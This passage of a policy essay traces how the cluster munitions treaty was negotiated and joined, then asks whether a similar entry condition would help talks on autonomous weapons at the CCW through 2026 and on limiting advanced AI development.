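On Wednesday 28 May, O'Ceallaigh presented the whole text as a package. Just before the afternoon session, Lebanon told him it would reject the treaty unless he added the word "strongly" to a clause encouraging past users to help with clearance. Britain agreed to the change. In the session, Zambia endorsed the package for the African states and warned that they would reconsider if anyone reopened it. Several other delegations followed. O'Ceallaigh then inserted the word as a "correction", and nobody objected. The conference accepted the text that evening and formally adopted it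 by consensus on Friday.

### Who joined

Adopting the text did not oblige a government to sign it. Estonia, Finland and Slovakia said at the close that they would have to think about whether to sign. Slovakia joined in 2015, but Estonia and Finland never signed. Venezuela, which had spoken firmly against transition periods, never signed either. Vanuatu, another participant, joined only in September 2025. Colombia and Iraq, which had attended as observers, became members.

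Of the fifteen states that endorsed the declaration with caveats, all but Finland eventually joined the treaty, more than their conduct in Wellington suggested. This supports the decision to accept their endorsements without asking what they meant by them, because a stricter condition, such as accepting the January draft as it stood, would have shut out most of the governments that had stockpiles to destroy.

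Lithuania, one of the fourteen, later became the first state to leave the Convention, citing the threat from Russia. Its withdrawal took effect in March 2025.

### The record since 2008

The Convention entered into force on 1 August 2010. In September 2026 it had 112 parties, and another 12 states had signed but not ratified it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). Since the Convention was adopted, 42 parties have destroyed 1.49 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions, according to DanChurchAid (2026), which cites that year's *Cluster Munition Monitor*, the campaigners' annual survey. No party has any declared stocks left to destroy, and there is no confirmed case of a party using the weapon.

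Countries outside the treaty still use cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch reports that Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine used them between mid-2025 and mid-2026. A researcher for the Monitor told The National that its researchers had also heard allegations of Israeli use in Lebanon and Palestine, and of Israeli or American use in Iran, but could not verify them (*Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions*, 2026). Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, and 87 percent of those whose status was known were civilians. The United States and Turkey have disclosed plans to transfer more of the weapons to Ukraine.

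According to the Dublin lists, none of the five confirmed users had a vote in 2008. Thailand and Ukraine were observers, and the other three did not attend. Nor did any of the nine countries where Human Rights Watch reports evidence of recent production have a vote. These include Poland and Romania, which were observers, and China, India, Israel, Russia and South Korea, which were absent. The condition did not cause this pattern, since governments that meant to keep the weapon had little reason to endorse a declaration against it.

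The Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) credits the treaty with "a powerful norm" and argues that the stigma against cluster munitions has influenced the behaviour of states generally. The evidence for this is good among members, several of which gave up weapons they had defended in Wellington three months earlier. It is weaker for other states, given the recent use and transfers, and Lithuania's withdrawal raises doubts about how well the norm will hold among members that feel threatened. Others conclude that the treaty disarmed the states least likely to use cluster munitions and left out the ones that matter most. This understates the treaty's effect, since Britain had used the weapons in Iraq as recently as 2003, but most of the danger now does come from states outside the treaty.

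CCW members, including the major powers, kept negotiating after Dublin, and by November 2011 they had a draft protocol, backed by the United States, that would have banned munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. About 50 states, many of them already bound by the Convention, refused to accept a text that would have given new legal cover to weapons they had banned. Because the CCW decides by consensus, their refusal blocked the protocol, and the CCW has produced no agreement on cluster munitions since. Critics who would have preferred a treaty that included the major powers need to account for this failure.

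## Autonomous weapons and AI, 2014 to 2026: the case for and against repeating the condition

The CCW took up autonomous weapons in 2014, about three years after its cluster munitions protocol failed, and the consensus rule soon caused the same trouble. By the Review Conference of December 2021 most members wanted a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States did not, and the conference only told a group of government experts to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Sixteen states responded by jointly warning against the abuse of consensus. Five of them (Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland) had endorsed the Wellington Declaration only with a caveat, so states were no longer divided as they had been in 2008.

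The talks went worse the following year. In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to adopt the agenda because its delegates could not travel to Geneva, which it blamed on sanctions. The dispute took up two of the meeting's five days. In July, Russia and India tried to stop campaigners from commenting on the draft report, and members could not agree whether to meet for ten or twenty days in 2023.

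India, Russia and the United States opposed a treaty, arguing that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. In a working paper that July, Russia argued that such weapons "do not act out of revenge, panic, or exasperation". Cuba replied that a tendency to panic might be a good thing. The United States, with Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, proposed "principles and good practices" instead of a treaty.

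### The 2022 proposal

Later that year Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic urged supporting states to negotiate elsewhere. Bonnie Docherty, who works for both, led the study, *An Agenda for Action*. It compares the treaties on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and finds four features that helped them succeed: a common purpose, decisions by vote, a tight deadline and inclusivity. Docherty wanted a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control or that target people, and regulate the rest.

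Human Rights Watch notes that states had to endorse the Wellington Declaration to take part in the Dublin negotiations, and proposes that states joining a new process should likewise "have to commit to a common purpose". In the CCW, by contrast, governments developing autonomous weapons help decide whether to restrict them.

But Docherty expects more from such a commitment than the Wellington Declaration achieved. She writes that a common purpose "ensures all negotiating parties are committed to work in good faith". In 2008 fifteen governments endorsed the Declaration while still trying to change the draft treaty.

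The condition is harder to reconcile with inclusivity. Human Rights Watch promises a process open to every state that accepts the aim, while others "can disengage and, if they choose, come on board at a later date". It even treats the absence of China, Russia and the United States from earlier talks as helpful, because it shifted attention to what the majority wanted. Inclusivity here means many countries from every region, along with campaigners, survivors and the Red Cross, but not the states with the most weapons. That choice is defensible, but it makes the condition matter more than it did in 2008, when a government could accept it by fax and still argue its case in the talks.

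Talks on autonomous weapons could set an equally mild condition by asking governments to endorse "meaningful human control". The phrase could serve the same purpose as "unacceptable harm" did in the Oslo Process, because a government can endorse it without deciding how much control it requires. Nigeria's defence minister used the phrase in New York in September 2026 when he called for effective rules.

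### Objections and replies

Many governments defend the CCW because the countries that make and use the weapons attend it. Human Rights Watch replies that more than half of the world's stockpilers of cluster munitions, and two-thirds of its producers and users, took part in the Oslo Process. It adds that a strong treaty can stigmatise a weapon even among states that never join.

Those figures count countries rather than weapons, and the countries with the largest stockpiles stayed out. The Oslo Process was still worthwhile because it won over mid-sized military powers such as Britain, France, Germany and Japan, though some of the weapons they gave up were old or of limited use. Autonomous weapons are new, and armies expect to need more of them. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026 (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

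Autonomous weapons may also be harder to stigmatize than cluster munitions, which leave unexploded submunitions that an expert can photograph and count. A drone's wreckage may not show whether the drone or its operator chose the target, because that depends on software.

Some states doubt that a treaty negotiated outside the UN would carry the same authority. Human Rights Watch points out that UN agencies took part in the landmine and cluster munition talks and that the UN secretary-general is the depositary of both treaties. The two treaties also compare well in membership. In 2022 the landmine treaty had 164 parties and the Convention on Cluster Munitions had 110, against 126 for the CCW and between 96 and 119 for its individual protocols. These points support negotiating outside the UN, but they don't address whether the entry condition was fair. States that had not endorsed the Declaration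 had no vote on the rule that excluded them. The best answer to this objection is that they could have endorsed it at any time.

The third objection concerns security. Defenders of the CCW often describe it as the place where states balance humanitarian and military concerns. Docherty answers that supporters of a treaty worry about security too, because they fear an arms race, faster wars and the spread of cheap autonomous weapons to armed groups. A treaty could also restrict development and production, whereas humanitarian law mostly covers use.

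This answers a different worry from that of military planners, who fear fighting without a weapon that the enemy has. A treaty that the enemy has not joined makes that more likely. Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions over the threat from Russia. An entry condition does not keep this concern out of the talks either, because allies of the absent powers can raise it, as they did in Dublin when they obtained Article 21.

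Some supporting states also said in private that leaving the CCW would look like bad faith, since they had long asked the convention to act. Docherty replied that the goal matters more than the forum. She noted that in 2019 CCW members had called their convention "an appropriate framework" for the subject, which does not make it the only one.

### The nuclear ban: a common purpose without a condition

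One of Docherty's three models had no entry condition. In 2016, 123 states voted in the UN General Assembly to hold talks on a binding treaty that would ban nuclear weapons and lead "towards their total elimination". Any UN member could take part in the talks without endorsing that aim.

The nuclear-armed states stayed away anyway. An Austrian ambassador closely involved in the talks named the "high unity of purpose among the negotiating States" as one of the key reasons the negotiations finished so quickly. The Netherlands did attend, and in July 2017 it cast the only vote against the treaty, with 122 states in favour and one abstaining. The talks used a two-thirds rule, so the Dutch vote did not block the treaty.

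This weakens the case for an entry condition, because most opponents of the nuclear ban treaty chose to stay away and the voting rule kept the one that attended from blocking it. The General Assembly route also has drawbacks. Campaigners and the Red Cross could not attend the closed meetings that settled the final text, whereas in Dublin they had spoken in the open talks on the definition of a cluster munition. The negotiators of the nuclear ban were united, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, which is a serious drawback.

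### The CCW tries again, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 CCW members asked their group of experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands, which chaired the group, wrote a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In May 2025 the General Assembly held informal consultations in New York, open to all UN members. That September Brazil told the CCW on behalf of 42 states that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

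The experts agreed on a final text in September 2026, after the United States and Russia had removed or weakened widely supported provisions. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text still gave "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". The organisation had urged states in 2022 to leave the CCW, but now urged them to adopt a negotiating mandate there.

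In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed treaty talks on AI weapons, with 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Four of the seven (Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand) had belonged to the Core Group that ran the Oslo Process.

The rest of the old Core Group was also active. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, drafted a slower mandate, with 30 days of talks over two years. Norway called for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". Pope Leo backed a Red Cross appeal for binding rules within a year.

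On 29 October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee to ask the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and nine abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The vote overstates support for a treaty, because an "instrument" need not be binding. A better measure is the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the CCW's Review Conference in November.

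At the start of the conference, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so members spent the week in informal meetings. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, two EU diplomats told Politico. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument".

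Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording of the mandate changed through the last night. On Friday afternoon it called for negotiations on a "framework protocol", a term that puzzled many delegates. "Framework protocol" was changed to a protocol, then to an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At around two in the morning, the text on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were no longer in the text by half past three.

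Members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but left its legal force undecided. Their experts will report in 2028. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland, all among the seven states that had proposed a treaty mandate, compromised in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Supporting states had made much the same decision in November 2006. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" (statement reproduced in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The result also closely resembles what Borrie had considered the worst possible outcome for cluster munitions, a mandate to keep talking.

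### Would leaving the CCW require a condition?

Løvold, who favours a treaty, concluded that states serious about rules on these weapons "will now have to pursue them elsewhere". Paul Hannon, replying to the article, agreed that the CCW is not the way to a treaty. Neither proposed an entry condition.

Governments seem to be in less of a hurry. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that supporting states are increasingly prepared to leave. He thought that whether they start something like the Oslo Process will depend on what the CCW produces in 2027 and 2028. Norway did not wait like this in 2006. Now that members have agreed a new mandate, any state that leaves before 2028 can expect to be accused of sabotage, as Borrie foresaw.

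If supporting states do leave, they may not need a condition to win a vote. Under a two-thirds rule, 98 votes can defeat up to 49 opponents. The CCW has 128 members, so if the 98 all belong to it, a treaty would pass even if the other 30 voted against it. That is a wider margin than the cluster munition treaty would have had if everyone had voted. This assumes that the 98 would stay united on a particular text, which the events of the last night in Geneva give some reason to doubt.

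The starting draft is the more pressing problem. The Dublin talks started from a strict text that the Core Group had written. The text of September 2026 came out of consensus talks and already includes American and Russian changes. If supporting states made it their basic proposal, they would need a two-thirds majority to strengthen its weak wording, under the same rule that protected the ban in 2008. They would do better to start from the earlier rolling text or write their own.

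A condition might still help, as it did in 2008. It would stop Russia from using procedural motions and give campaigners something definite to ask of undecided governments. The most important governments are probably those of Britain, France, Germany and Japan. All four endorsed the Wellington Declaration even though they disliked the draft treaty, and they might also endorse a declaration on meaningful human control if it committed them to no more than Wellington did.

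### Advanced AI in general

The case for repeating the condition is much harder to make for a treaty that limits the development of advanced AI. A weapons ban does some good with every state that joins. Once Britain had destroyed its cluster munitions, British forces could not use them again, whatever Russia did. But if the danger is that someone will build an AI system that nobody can control, a single developer outside the treaty could build it, even if a hundred states without such developers had joined.

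American and Chinese companies lead AI development, so a limit on development that the United States and China did not join would not cover most of the work it was meant to restrain. It might also encourage developers in member states to move elsewhere. Rules on how members themselves use AI could help even without those two countries. For instance, a group of states could agree never to let software launch a nuclear weapon, and each would be a little safer.

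Organisers of such talks would find it hard to decide how much an entry condition should require. If they required states to accept a cap on AI development in advance, the leading powers would probably stay away. If they required as little as the Wellington Declaration did, the United States and China could endorse the condition and then try to weaken the text. A two-thirds voting rule might block their amendments, but they could then walk out, as the United States did at the landmine talks in 1997.

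The usual reply is that early members can set the terms and others can join later, as Human Rights Watch expects for autonomous weapons. Some evidence supports this. The landmine treaty grew from 121 signatories in December 1997 to 164 parties by 2022, and Colombia and Iraq joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions after attending the Dublin conference as observers. But China, Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty. A weapons ban can be useful for decades before they join, whereas a limit on AI development would need the leading countries to join before their companies had built the systems it covered.

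Early members could try to speed this up. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply chips and chipmaking equipment that the leading AI developers need, and a group of states with large markets could bar AI systems that did not meet its standards. Few producers of cluster munitions faced such pressure. However, governments would have to be willing to confront Washington, and in November 2026 Japan and South Korea were resisting binding rules even on autonomous weapons.
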